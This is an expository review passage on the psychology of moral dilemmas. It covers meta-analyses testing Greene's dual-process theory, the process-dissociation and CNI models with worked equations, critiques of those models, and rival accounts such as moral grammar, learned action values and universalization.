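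Paul Rehren (2024) found no statistically significant effect in 68 studies with 14,003 participants in total. Fahrenwaldt, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive deontology?*, found a small but significant effect in 139 studies. Rehren measured the effect as *g*, which is close to the *d* used in the disgust research. Fahrenwaldt and colleagues used an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a deontological answer when people rely on intuition with the odds when they deliberate. A standard formula converts one measure into the other:

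*d* ≈ ln(odds ratio) × √3 / π

| | Rehren | Fahrenwaldt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers or reports | 44 | 80 |
| Studies | 68 | 139 |
| Reported effect | *g* = 0.06 | odds ratio = 1.18 |
| Effect on a common scale | 0.06 | about 0.09 |
| 95% confidence interval on that scale | 0.00 to 0.12 | about 0.05 to 0.13 |

The estimates are close and the intervals overlap. Rehren's result just missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.057), while Fahrenwaldt and colleagues had roughly twice as many studies, so they could measure a tiny effect more precisely. If half of people give the deontological answer after deliberating, an odds ratio of 1.18 means that about 54% give it when they rely on intuition. For comparison, in the survey by Awad and colleagues, replacing the switch case with the footbridge case changed the share of people giving each answer by thirty percentage points.

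The effect's small size also helps explain why individual experiments disagreed. If the true effect is 0.09, a simple experiment comparing two groups would need almost 4,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. The studies in Rehren's analysis had 195 people on average, which gives about a 10% chance. Even the large experiment by Tinghög and colleagues could easily have missed it.

The two teams also used different sets of studies. Rehren included only studies that tried to influence deliberation through cognitive load, prior exhaustion, time limits, or instructions or prompts. He also aimed to include only judgments about what someone should do, not answers about what participants themselves would do. The two can differ, because people may think that pushing the man is right but doubt that they could bring themselves to do it.

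The true effect may be even smaller than these averages. In Rehren's data, small studies with results against Greene's theory seemed to be missing, as we would expect if such studies were harder to publish. One standard correction reduced the effect to −0.02. Another gave −0.11, a significant effect in the opposite direction to the one Greene's theory predicts, but this method often overcorrects. The peer-reviewed studies averaged 0.08 and the others −0.05, although the difference was not quite significant.

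Greene had recommended testing the theory only with personal dilemmas that divide opinion, since these should produce the strongest conflict. But the effect in studies that used only such dilemmas was 0.05, again not significant.

Supporters of the theory could reply that the experimenters had not interfered with deliberation enough. The studies in which a check suggested that the method had worked support this reply a little. Their average effect was 0.11 and statistically significant, but it was not significantly larger than the effect in the other studies. When researchers combined several methods, which should have interfered with deliberation most, people's answers moved slightly in the opposite direction. Rehren pointed out that if the methods did fail, the experiments can't count as evidence for the theory either.

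A small average effect could hide larger effects in different directions. The results in Rehren's analysis varied a lot, and the average effect was a significant 0.15 among European participants and also among students. Greene's theory does not predict these particular differences, and it is hard to tell whether they reflect something real about those groups or just how researchers ran the studies.

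### People who tend to reflect

Claim 2 gets better support from comparisons between people. Many of these use the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Greene (2012) had some participants take this test before a set of dilemmas and others after. Taking the test first made people's answers more utilitarian, and people who scored higher on it also gave more utilitarian answers. In a second experiment, participants read an argument defending Julie and Mark, the brother and sister who slept together. A strong argument was more persuasive than a weak one, but only when people had extra time to think. Reflection can therefore influence moral judgments, even about a case famous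 for people's refusal to change their minds.

Patil and colleagues provided the most thorough evidence, in eight studies with 4,204 people. They measured reasoning with questionnaires, performance on tasks and differences in brain anatomy, and found that better or more habitual reasoners tended to give more utilitarian answers. Several of the studies also used process dissociation, which estimates people's utilitarian and deontological tendencies separately. Separate estimates were important because good reasoners might give utilitarian answers simply because they are less upset by the thought of harming someone. However, reasoning was associated with a stronger utilitarian tendency and had no relationship with concern about causing harm.

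A similar pattern appeared when real money was at stake. *Pilih Kepentingan Banyak Orang atau Hak Individu?*, a 2026 article in the Indonesian newspaper *Jawa Pos*, describes an experiment in which 321 American adults could take a dollar from one person so that five others would each receive a dollar. About 69% did so, and those who did better on a pattern test and were more open to changing their minds were more likely to take the dollar. However, taking a dollar is far less serious than killing someone. Results from sacrificial dilemmas are also more mixed than these examples suggest. Researchers who combined three studies of intelligence, with 675 participants, found no relationship between intelligence and utilitarian answers.

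Even a reliable correlation would not show that people deliberate when they give utilitarian answers. Someone who enjoys difficult questions may have thought years ago about killing one person to save five, and now find the utilitarian answer obvious. Reflective people may also have different intuitions to begin with. Beucler and De Neys (2026), in *When fast is right and slow is wrong (rethinking intuition and deliberation)*, argue from research on reasoning that smarter people tend to have better intuitions, so their advantage does not come only from correcting bad ones. Moral dilemmas have no agreed answers by which to judge intuitions better or worse, but reflective people's utilitarian answers could likewise come from intuition.

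This would explain results that otherwise seem to conflict. Reasoning ability can predict which answers people give even if interfering with their reasoning while they answer makes almost no difference.

### Two processes without two speeds

In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (2023), De Neys argues that much research on fast and slow thinking, including moral psychology, mistakenly assumes that one type of answer can come only from deliberation. He calls this assumption exclusivity. It appears in theories of logical reasoning that attribute errors to a failure to correct a faulty intuition, and in Greene's theory, which treats the utilitarian answer as one that people must work out.

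On De Neys's alternative, Ruth and Tom may each have both intuitions, but in different strengths. If Ruth's intuition against killing is much stronger, she will refuse and probably keep to that answer when she thinks again. If Tom's intuition in favour of saving the five is much stronger, he will choose to save them just as quickly and be just as likely to keep to his answer. People whose two intuitions are about equally strong are the most likely to change their answers. Deliberation still matters on this account, but it doesn't inherently lead people towards the utilitarian answer.

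In his reply, *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow*, Greene gives up the contrast in speed for sacrificial dilemmas. He still argues, mainly from the studies of brain damage, that there are two processes, one emotional and one rational, and not just two intuitions. He concludes that the theory "gets much right, but needs revision".

The revised theory could be true. A process can be rational without being slow, as when a driver sees two queues at a toll booth and joins the shorter one. Tom might likewise compare five deaths with one in an instant, using a process quite unlike Ruth's alarm. But the revised theory drops claim 2, that utilitarian judgments *need* slow, conscious thought. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that deliberation sometimes leads people to a utilitarian answer.

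Giving up the claim that utilitarian answers are slower also removes one reason for trusting them more. In *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy* (2020), De Neys had already criticised the assumption that an answer must be correct because it comes from deliberation. If many utilitarian answers do not come from deliberation, that assumption would not justify trusting them even if it were true. Tom might also be rationalising, as Ruth might. If he said "push" the moment he heard the question, his explanation that five lives outweigh one may be the reason for his answer, or he may have thought of it afterwards.

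## What "deontological" and "utilitarian" answers measure

Suppose Tom says "push" because five lives outweigh one. He may care a great deal about the five, or he may care so little about killing a man that any small benefit would be enough for him. Researchers would record the same utilitarian answer in either case.

Ruth's "no" is just as ambiguous. She may be respecting a rule against killing, or she may dislike interfering in anything. Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020) argue in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making* that a single answer cannot distinguish between such motives. Researchers have to change the dilemma and see whether the answer changes too. If Tom would flip the switch whether it saved five people or only one, the number of lives doesn't explain his choice. If Ruth would also refuse to act when a moral rule required her to, she is probably not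 following rules.

### Separating two tendencies

In *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, Conway and Gawronski (2013) measured the two inclinations separately using process dissociation, a method from memory research. They wrote two versions of each of ten dilemmas. In one version of a driving dilemma, a mother carrying a child falls in front of your car, and you can avoid them only by swerving into an old lady. In the other version, you can avoid them only by swerving into a group of children. Someone who cares only about the outcome should swerve in the first version but not the second, while someone who objects to causing harm whatever the outcome should refuse to swerve in either.

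The method treats each answer as the result of up to two steps. With probability U, concern for the outcome decides the answer. If it doesn't, then with probability D, an objection to causing harm decides it. If neither does, the model assumes that the person accepts the harm. This gives two equations for how often people reject harm:

- Harm brings no net benefit: rejection rate = U + (1 − U) × D
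- Harm brings a net benefit: rejection rate = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives U. Dividing the second rejection rate by (1 − U) then gives D. The table shows this calculation for two imaginary groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects harm that brings no net benefit | 80% | 55% |
| Rejects harm that brings a net benefit | 50% | 25% |
| U | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 | 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.30 |
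| D | 0.50 / 0.70 = 0.71 | 0.25 / 0.70 = 0.36 |

In an ordinary sacrificial dilemma, where the harm brings a net benefit, group B gives the utilitarian answer 75% of the time and group A 50%. U is the same in both groups, and group B differs only in objecting less to harm, including harm that does no good. A researcher who saw only the answers might mistake this difference for a greater concern for saving lives.

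Conway and Gawronski found that people with a higher D reported more empathic concern and were more religious, while people with a higher U enjoyed thinking more. Cognitive load reduced U but not D, and encouraging empathy increased D but not U. These results fit Greene's theory well.

The utilitarian (U) and deontological (D) tendencies are almost independent. Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch (2020), in *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations*, cite an analysis of 40 studies in which the average correlation between them was 0.10. If they were opposite ends of one scale, people with a high U would usually have a low D.

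Ludwig and colleagues also used the method to study personal force and harm used as a means, two features that separate the footbridge case from the switch case. Both features raised D, as we would expect if they set off an alarm, but they also lowered U. People may therefore refuse to push the man partly because they give less weight to saving the five, and not only because they object more to the killing.

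Ludwig and colleagues point to evidence that D can reflect explicit thought about moral principles as well as emotion. In *Is it fair to kill one to save five*, Conway (2024) says that U and D describe patterns in people's answers, not psychological mechanisms or philosophical commitments. Ruth could have a high D because the idea of harming people horrifies her or because she has a firm principle against it.

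### Adding a preference for doing nothing

In all the dilemmas used for process dissociation, causing harm requires acting, so someone who prefers not to act will have a high D. *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) introduced the CNI model to deal with this, adding dilemmas in which a moral norm requires people to act. In one version of its transplant dilemma, a surgeon considers killing a patient for his organs, which a norm forbids, and in another the surgeon considers stopping a colleague from doing so, which a norm requires.

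In the model, the consequences determine a person's answer with probability C. If they don't, the norm determines it with probability N. If neither does, the person chooses inaction with probability I and action otherwise, so an I of 0.5 means no preference between the two. The table gives the resulting equations and the share of participants who favoured acting in the transplant dilemma in the first 2017 study.

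| Norm | Benefits of acting | Probability of favouring action | Transplant dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids acting | Greater than costs | C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 26% |
| Forbids acting | Smaller than costs | (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 20% |
| Requires acting | Greater than costs | C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 78% |
| Requires acting | Smaller than costs | (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 67% |

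In this dilemma, changing the norm moved people's answers by about 50 percentage points, while changing the consequences moved them by 6 to 11. The researchers combined the answers to six such dilemmas and estimated the values of C, N and I that best fitted them. Gawronski points out in *Consequences, Norms, and Generalized Inaction in Moral Dilemmas* that 24 questions (six dilemmas in four versions) are too few to estimate these values for one person, so researchers could use the model to compare groups, but an interviewer couldn't use it to find out why Ruth refused.

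The 2017 paper reported eight studies. Women were more sensitive to moral norms (N) than men (0.33 against 0.15 in one study, and 0.40 against 0.26 in another) and had a somewhat stronger preference for inaction (I). I was higher when researchers asked people what they would do than when they asked what was acceptable (0.61 against 0.48 in one study, and 0.58 against 0.44 in another). Some deontological answers may therefore reflect reluctance to do something oneself more than a belief that it is wrong.

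The most important result for Greene's theory was that cognitive load increased the general preference for inaction (I), from 0.47 to 0.52 in one study and from 0.46 to 0.55 in another. Load had no significant effect on sensitivity to consequences (C) or to moral norms (N). According to *Conflicting Evidence against a Dual-Process Theory of Moral Judgement*, the researchers concluded that load makes people more inclined to do nothing, not less sensitive to consequences.

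This may look like an explanation of the 2013 result, in which load seemed to reduce concern for outcomes. The equations show that it isn't one. If the CNI model is correct, U in process dissociation is the same quantity as C, while D is a mixture of N and I:

D = N + (1 − N) × I

A stronger preference for inaction should therefore raise D without changing U. In 2013, however, load lowered U and didn't change D, so the two sets of results disagree. C fell slightly under load in both of the newer studies, from 0.21 to 0.18 and from 0.21 to 0.17, in the direction Greene's theory predicts, but differences that small could easily be due to chance. These small differences and the tiny average effect in meta-analyses of such experiments suggest that load has little effect on concern for consequences.

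### Whose norms and whose consequences?

Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, doubt that the CNI model separates what it is meant to separate. Their first objection is that a preference for inaction can itself be deontological. The rule "first, do no harm" forbids harmful acts without requiring anyone to prevent harm, so a person who followed it consistently would have a high I. Gawronski and colleagues largely accept this but still think I and N are worth distinguishing, because the same change can affect them differently. In one of the studies of question wording, for instance, asking what people would do raised I but lowered N.

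Baron and Goodwin also argue that the norms in different versions of a dilemma differ in strength. A surgeon who kills a patient breaks a much stronger rule than one who fails to stop a colleague from killing. The consequences change too, since stopping a colleague may undermine authority or provoke retaliation. Gawronski and colleagues reply that the model should detect unequal norms, since they would show up as a preference for inaction. That is fair, but it means that a high I score may reflect only the common view that killing is worse than letting die.

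The most damaging objection is that participants may disagree with the researchers about what the norms and consequences are. In one dilemma, guerrillas will behead a journalist unless they receive a ransom. The researchers assumed that a norm requires paying, because paying would save the journalist's life. But many people believe in a norm against paying kidnappers. Someone who refuses to pay for that reason is following a norm, yet the model counts the refusal as violating one.

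Such disagreements could explain why some answers in the first 2017 study went against both the norm and the consequences. In that study, 29% of answers favoured acting when both opposed it, and 32% opposed acting when both favoured it. Baron and Goodwin asked 100 people to judge the norms and consequences for themselves. For the ransom dilemma and another from the original set, between 26% and 40% of answers went against both the norm and the consequences as the researchers had classified them. By the participants' own classification, only 4% to 9% did.

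Baron and Goodwin acknowledge that some participants may have adjusted their views of the norms and consequences to match the answer they had just given. Such post-hoc rationalisation would make their answers look more consistent than they were. But it could hardly explain the objections some people wrote down, such as that nobody should ever pay a ransom.

Gawronski and colleagues reply that N describes only how people's answers change when the norm changes. People can answer as if they were following a norm without consciously thinking about it. The model also fitted the data in 21 of 23 published studies. They now recommend dropping the ransom dilemma, because changing the norm in this dilemma had no effect on people's answers in six of the eight 2017 studies and the opposite of the intended effect in the other two. When they removed it and repeated their 24 comparisons between groups,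 only one result changed from significant to non-significant.

This is a good defence of the model as a summary of people's answers, but a weaker one of calling N "sensitivity to moral norms". The model uses three numbers to fit four rates, so fitting them well is not a demanding test, and a good fit cannot show what participants were responding to. If they followed the supposed norm because they expected it to produce better results, N would rise even though they cared only about consequences.

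### What happens when people think about reasons

The CNI model can help test whether reasoning leads people away from deontological answers. In three experiments, Nyx Ng, Dillon Luke and Bertram Gawronski had people judge 48 dilemmas after telling some to think about reasons for their choices and others to rely on their intuitions. According to Kara-Yakoubian, the experiments had 165, 249 and 503 participants. People who thought about reasons were more sensitive to norms in all three experiments, but more sensitive to consequences in only one.

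Thinking about reasons strengthened deontological judgments, which should not have happened if those judgments came only from emotion and reasoning always opposed them. Looking for reasons seems to have produced the effect. Spending longer on the dilemmas did not explain it, and neither did paying more attention to one's own reactions, since people in the third experiment who reflected on their intuitions showed no similar increase.

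The experiments also bear on claim 3, that people produce their reasons after they have judged. Looking for reasons *before* judging changed people's judgments, so the reasons did more than justify judgments already made. But the experiments didn't control which reasons people thought of. Some people may have worked out what they believed was right. Others may have chosen the answer that would be easiest to defend to someone else, such as "I won't kill an innocent person", which would fit Haidt's model.

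### Callousness and concern for everyone

If some people say "push" because they don't mind killing, utilitarian answers should be more common among callous people. In 2011, Daniel Bartels and David Pizarro found that people who scored higher on measures of psychopathy, willingness to manipulate others, and the feeling that life is meaningless gave more utilitarian answers to sacrificial dilemmas. These were questionnaire scores among ordinary people, not clinical diagnoses.

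Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015), in *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, tested whether people who give utilitarian answers to these dilemmas also share utilitarianism's equal concern for everyone. People who gave more utilitarian answers identified less with humanity as a whole, had more egocentric attitudes and were more lenient about clear moral wrongs. They were no more likely to hold views that express impartial concern for others, even after the researchers controlled for antisocial tendencies.

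The models help explain the link with psychopathy. Conway's *The Process Dissociation of Moral Judgments* describes a study that replicated Bartels and Pizarro's finding and then estimated U and D separately. People with more antisocial traits had a lower D but not a higher U. Like group B in the table, they objected less to harm but were no more concerned about outcomes.

Under the CNI model, very antisocial people may be *less* concerned about outcomes. In one of the 2017 studies, a group with low psychopathy scores had a C of 0.27, an N of 0.36 and an I of 0.59, while a group with high scores had 0.13, 0.00 and 0.53. With these figures, the first equation in the CNI table gives utilitarian answers 46% of the time for the low-scoring group and 54% for the high-scoring group, even though the high-scoring group's answers depend only half as much on the consequences.

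Careless answering could also explain those figures. Someone who answered every question by tossing a coin would have a C and an N of zero and an I of 0.5, which is close to the result for the high-psychopathy group. But carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Gawronski and colleagues generally use attention checks to catch people who don't read the dilemmas, and they report that the lower N has appeared again in later studies.

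Kahane and colleagues (2018) argued in *Beyond sacrificial harm* that researchers should measure the two sides of utilitarianism separately. Their Oxford Utilitarianism Scale asks people how far they agree with nine statements. Four concern *instrumental harm*, for example, that it is right to harm an innocent person if this is necessary to help several others. Five concern *impartial beneficence*, for example, that a person must sacrifice their own leg if that is the only way to save someone else's life in an emergency.

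Among ordinary people, accepting one kind of statement did little to predict whether they accepted the other. People with more empathic concern tended to score higher on impartial beneficence but lower on instrumental harm. Among moral philosophers, the two scores were closely related, as we would expect of people who have thought about the theory that connects them. Tom's willingness to push the man is therefore very weak evidence about whether he would give much of his income to distant strangers.

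*Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good* (Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues, 2018), a reply that Greene co-wrote, argues that utilitarian answers to sacrificial dilemmas express genuine moral concern, both in philosophers and in ordinary people. One piece of evidence is that philosophers who call themselves consequentialists accept sacrificial harm more often than deontologists do. This supports calling the answers "utilitarian", but it doesn't show why other people give them. As *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* points out, philosophers and ordinary people may give the same answer for different reasons.

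The evidence from process dissociation is more useful to their case. In the 2013 study, people who cared more about being moral had both a higher U and a higher D, which would be strange if U measured only coldness. The two sides in this dispute are therefore closer than their titles suggest. Utilitarian answers come partly from concern about how many people die and partly from a weak objection to killing, and callous people give more of them because their objection is weaker. But concern for the people in a dilemma is much less than the impartial concern for everyone that utilitarianism requires.

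Many researchers ask whether a sacrifice is *acceptable*, although utilitarians think it is *required*. Some people may therefore also give utilitarian answers because they think the sacrifice is permissible but optional. Gouiran and Cova (2024), in *Intellectually Rigorous but Morally Tolerant*, cite two studies in which people who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test were more likely to hold this view (correlations of 0.17 and 0.29) but no more likely to call the sacrifice required (−0.03 and −0.13).

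Gouiran and Cova suspected that reflective people are simply more tolerant, so they measured how harshly people judged minor wrongs that had nothing to do with saving lives. In two studies with 455 and 428 participants, more reflective people judged these wrongs more leniently, and their leniency helped to account statistically for their utilitarian answers. This weakens the best evidence for claim 2, that utilitarian judgments need deliberation, because that evidence came from comparing more and less reflective people. But it does not remove that evidence entirely, because Patil and colleagues found that better reasoners had a higher U, whereas someone who was merely more tolerant of harm would have a lower D.

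### Three assumptions behind the labels

Quinlan and Cohen make a more general objection. They argue that researchers can infer how someone reasoned from a yes-or-no answer only if three assumptions are true:

1. Exclusivity: people use only consequentialist or non-consequentialist reasoning.
2. Prescription: each kind of reasoning always favours the same answer.
3. Infallibility: neither kind of reasoning ever makes mistakes.

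Suppose half the participants in a study say "yes". If exclusivity is false, those who did may have been guessing, or asking themselves what a good person would do. If prescription is false, a person who reasons about consequences might say "no", perhaps because she thinks the one person's life is worth more to others. If infallibility is false, all the participants might have reasoned about consequences, and half made a mistake.

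The second assumption looks doubtful even for widely used dilemmas. Kahane and Nicholas Shackel gave five professional philosophers the set that Koenigs's team had used to test patients with vmPFC damage. The philosophers thought that only 48% of the personal dilemmas and 45% of the impersonal ones involved a choice between a utilitarian and a deontological option.

Quinlan and Cohen argue that process dissociation and the CNI model depend on the same assumptions. This is mostly right, although the models rely on weaker versions of those assumptions. Both models allow one person to have more than one tendency, and the CNI model adds a third. But researchers still have to decide in advance which answer each tendency favours, and neither model accounts for mistakes.

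To see how much mistakes matter, suppose a fifth of group A's answers were coin tosses. Its rejection rates would change from 80% and 50% to 74% and 50%, and its U would fall from 0.30 to 0.24. The group would appear to care less about outcomes even though it had only answered less carefully. Baron and Goodwin raise the same worry about the differences between men and women, suggesting that men may have had a lower N because they paid less attention to everything. Such errors distort the estimates without making them meaningless, and researchers can reduce them by checking that people have read the questions.

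Quinlan and Cohen conclude from these assumptions and the vagueness of Greene's predictions that his theory is unfalsifiable. They challenge its supporters to name a result that would contradict the theory. No one could do so if researchers always treated a "yes" as proof of deliberation, because counting utilitarian answers would never show that people had reached them in some other way. But Greene defined the labels by the content of the answers, so a researcher can call Tom's answer utilitarian and still ask whether he deliberated. Bago and De Neys investigated this question and found that most people who ended with a utilitarian answer had started with one.

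The original theory was falsifiable, and researchers have since found some results that contradict it. It predicted that utilitarian answers would be slower than deontological ones, and Greene has given up that prediction for sacrificial dilemmas. The studies of patients with vmPFC damage could also have contradicted the theory.

The charge is stronger against the "soft" versions that have replaced the original "hard" theory. *The Dual Process Model Is Dead; Long Live the Dual Process Model* (Conway, 2020) summarises five studies with 1,527 participants that contradicted the hard theory but partly supported a soft one. In the soft versions that Ludwig and colleagues describe, emotion and deliberation can each contribute to both kinds of answer, but emotion matters more for deontological answers and deliberation more for utilitarian ones. Almost any single result is compatible with that claim.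 To make it testable, its supporters would have to specify how much more each process matters, and measure emotion and deliberation independently of the answers they are meant to explain.

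## Other explanations of how people apply moral rules

Even the soft versions of Greene's theory treat emotion as the main source of deontological judgments. Several psychologists and philosophers have proposed instead that a quick refusal comes from a rule, from past learning or from reasoning that the person isn't aware of. Ruth, for example, might refuse to push the man because she knows a rule against killing and sees at once that pushing would break it.

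### Familiar rules take little effort

The philosophers Ron Mallon and Shaun Nichols questioned an assumption behind many experiments on fast and slow judgment, that conscious reasoning always takes a lot of time and working memory. Applying a familiar rule takes little of either, unlike long division. A driver who stops at a red light is following a rule she could easily state, and she could do so while memorising digits. If people apply "don't kill innocent people" in the same way, a fast judgment isn't evidence that they didn't use the rule.

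Mallon and Nichols also distinguished explaining a judgment from justifying it. When an interviewer asked why it was wrong for Julie and Mark to have sex, a student could have answered "because it's incest". That answer may correctly explain why she condemned it, even if she can't justify having a rule against incest. The interviewers wanted a justification, so moral dumbfounding may show only that people can't defend their rules, not that they have none.

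In a 2006 experiment, Nichols and Mallon replaced the people in the trolley cases with teacups. A mother forbids her child to break any cups, and a toy truck is about to smash several. In one story the child diverts the truck towards a single cup, and in another the child stops it by throwing a cup at it. People were more likely to say that the child had broken the rule in the throwing story. Hardly anyone is horrified by a broken teacup, so a distinction much like the one between switch and footbridge can arise without strong emotion. However, most people thought that throwing the cup was all right, all things considered, so something more than a broken rule must make people refuse to push a man. It could be emotion, or the rule against killing could simply matter more.

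### An unconscious moral grammar

English speakers can tell at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, often without knowing which rule it breaks. The legal scholar John Mikhail (2007), in *Universal moral grammar*, proposed that people judge right and wrong in a similar way, using principles they know unconsciously and partly from birth.

On this theory, Ruth's mind first has to turn the footbridge story into a description of who does what, what each act causes, and which effects the bystander intends or merely foresees. It then applies two principles that lawyers would recognise: a prohibition of intentional battery (roughly, deliberate harmful contact without consent) and the doctrine of double effect. In the switch case, the trolley hits the one person as a side effect, so Ruth judges the act permissible. In the footbridge case, the bystander intends the battery as his means of saving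 the five, so she judges it wrong, and any horror she feels comes after this analysis.

The best argument for the theory is that people have to understand a situation before it can alarm them. Ruth has only heard some sentences about a bridge, and they can't alarm her until she has understood who would do what to whom. Christensen and Gomila (2026), in *Rethinking Moral Judgment*, describe results that fit this. They had written dilemmas that varied in whether the harm was personal, intended, avoidable and beneficial to the person causing it, and they asked people how emotionally aroused they felt. Personal harm alone made no difference, but people felt most aroused when the harm was personal, intended, avoidable and in the agent's own interest. An intention to harm can only upset people more if they have already noticed it.

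This shows that some analysis comes before the feeling, but not that the analysis is enough to produce the judgment. In the same data, more arousing dilemmas received more deontological answers. Christensen and Gomila also cite the patients with vmPFC damage as support for Greene. If those patients can still tell means from side effects, their greater willingness to push suggests that the judgment normally depends on a feeling as well as the analysis.

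Double effect also doesn't explain all the judgments that the theory is meant to explain. The one person is a means of saving the others in the loop case, in the trapdoor version of the footbridge case, and when the bystander pushes him. Yet people are much more willing to flip the switch or open the trapdoor than to push him.

Mikhail's case for innateness relies partly on the argument that children know moral principles they have too little experience to have learned. He said the overall evidence gave "at least modest support" for an innate moral faculty. A recent test, *Early ethics* (Jean-Tron, Garduño-Espinosa and colleagues, 2026), was less encouraging. It gave child-friendly dilemmas to 75 mothers and their children, aged three to six, at a hospital in Mexico City. In these dilemmas, a rolling ball replaced the trolley, and the children in its path could get hurt but not die.

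| How to save five children from the ball | Mothers who would do it | Children who would do it |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect it towards one child | 83% | 65% |
| Drop one child into its path through a trapdoor | 60% | 55% |
| Push one child into its path | 23% | 45% |

The mothers clearly distinguished all three cases. The children's answers fell in the same order, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. With only 75 children, the researchers could easily have missed a weak version of the adult pattern. Still, the gap between mothers and children suggests that much of the pattern develops after the age of six, perhaps through learning.

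### Values attached to actions

In 2013, Fiery Cushman and the neuroscientist Molly Crockett separately proposed that people learn to avoid harmful actions much as they learn other habits. Both drew on research into reinforcement learning, which distinguishes two ways of choosing an action. A person can plan by imagining what each action would bring about, or can rely on a stored value for the action itself, based on how it has turned out before.

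Suppose young Ruth pushes a playmate, who cries, and her father scolds her. The value she attaches to pushing then moves part of the way towards this bad result:

new value = old value + learning rate × (result − old value)

If the learning rate is 0.2 and every push has a result of −10, the value of pushing falls from 0 to −2 after one push, −3.6 after two and −6.7 after five, and then approaches −10. After enough pushes, Ruth can feel that pushing is wrong without thinking about anyone crying.

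On the footbridge, this learned value competes with planning. Suppose that pushing has a learned value of −10 and refraining has a learned value of 0. Planning counts only deaths, so it gives −1 for pushing and −5 for refraining. If w is the weight that a person gives to planning, the total values are:

- Pushing: w × (−1) + (1 − w) × (−10) = 9w − 10
- Refraining: w × (−5) + (1 − w) × 0 = −5w

Pushing has the higher value only if 9w − 10 is greater than −5w, so w must exceed 10/14, or about 0.71. Tom pushes because his w is 0.8. Ruth has the same learned values and counts the deaths in the same way, but she refuses because her w is only 0.6.

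The numbers are invented, but they show how this account differs from a simple alarm. If pushing would save fifty people, the threshold falls to about 0.17, and Ruth pushes too. If no one has ever been scolded for flipping a railway switch, that action has a learned value of 0, and anyone who gives planning any weight decides the switch case by the number of deaths.

Crockett included a third system, an inborn tendency to hold back when something bad seems likely. This tendency could help explain the general preference for inaction that the CNI model measures.

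Some of the best evidence for learned values comes from pretend violence. In a 2012 experiment by Cushman, Kurt Gray, Allison Gaffey and Wendy Berry Mendes, participants performed pretend harmful acts, such as hitting an experimenter's artificial leg with a hammer. Their blood vessels constricted more than when they watched someone else perform these acts or made similar movements that didn't look harmful. They knew that nobody would get hurt, so planning over outcomes can't easily explain the reaction. Learned values would also explain why personal force affects moral judgments, since people have a lot of experience with shoving but almost none with trapdoors.

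If a negative value were attached to shoving in general, though, people would object to more actions than they do. Most people accept knocking someone off a footbridge on the way to a switch, and nobody minds children pushing swings and wheelbarrows. The value must be attached to something more specific, such as shoving a person in order to use him, and recognising such an action requires some of the analysis that Mikhail described.

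### Working out a rule from examples

Nichols has argued that children can also learn rules by sound statistical inference. His central idea is that a narrow rule gains support when all the examples fit it, because if a wider rule applied, some examples would probably fall outside the narrow one.

Suppose a child wonders whether her parents forbid only breaking other people's things, or also letting them get broken. The narrow rule covers 10 types of behaviour and the wide rule covers 20, including the same 10. She has heard five scoldings, all for breaking something. If each scolding is equally likely to concern any type of behaviour that the rule covers, the probabilities of these five are:

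- Under the narrow rule: (1/10)^5
- Under the wide rule: (1/20)^5

The first is 2^5, or 32, times the second. Even if she had first thought the wide rule twice as likely, she should now favour the narrow one by 16 to 1.

This would give her a typically deontological rule, which forbids doing harm but not allowing it. She would not need an alarm, an innate principle or anyone to tell her that acts are worse than omissions. Nichols and his colleagues found that adults reason in roughly this way when they see examples of people breaking an unfamiliar rule. If all the examples fit a narrow rule, they tend to infer that rule.

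Small children may not acquire morality the way adults learn made-up rules. The calculation also depends heavily on how the examples arise. Parents may scold mostly for breakages because they notice these more easily than failures to prevent them. If so, a child can infer much less about the rule from the lack of scolding for such failures, and the ratio of 32 to 1 is far too high.

### What if everyone felt free to do it?

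People also object to acts they have never heard anyone forbid. They might do this by asking what would happen if everyone felt free to act the same way, an idea that goes back to Kant. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) studied this possibility in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*. The words "felt free" matter because everyone is free to become a dentist without society collapsing, even though it would collapse if everyone did.

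In one study's main story, 20 people on holiday fish in the same lake, and John wants to use a powerful new hook. The fish can survive if up to two people use it, but will certainly die out if more than seven do. John knows that nobody else is going to use the hook, so he will do no harm. In one version, the others don't want to use it. In the other, they would all like to but have decided not to because they are worried about the fish. Among 608 people who read this story or similar ones, 76% thought the plan was acceptable when nobody else was interested, but 44% did when everyone was.

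John's act has the same consequences in both versions, so a judgment based on what he will actually bring about shouldn't change. A new fishing hook is also unlikely to set off an emotional alarm. The researchers modelled the judgment like this:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ × (U(0) − U(n)) + β))

U(0) is how well things would go if nobody used the hook, and U(n) is how well they would go if everyone who wanted to use it did. τ is how strongly the difference between U(0) and U(n) affects the judgment, and β is a general tendency to disapprove. If τ is 2 and β is 0, the chance of approval is 50% when U(n) equals U(0), but 12% when U(n) is one unit lower.

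Participants might instead have inferred from the others' restraint that the community had a norm against the hook. To test this, the researchers wrote two versions in which everyone else avoided the hook out of commitment to traditional fishing. When too many hooks would have destroyed the fish population, 51% thought it was acceptable for John to use his. When any number of hooks would have been harmless, 93% did. A norm alone can't explain the difference, because everyone else avoided the hook in both versions.

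These effects are large, but they come from a minority of people. In a later study, participants judged six versions of the story, each with a different number of interested fishermen. 55% always approved, 18% always disapproved, and 27% changed their answers between versions. The study excluded half of its 700 participants for failing questions about the story, so people who found it confusing had little influence on the results.

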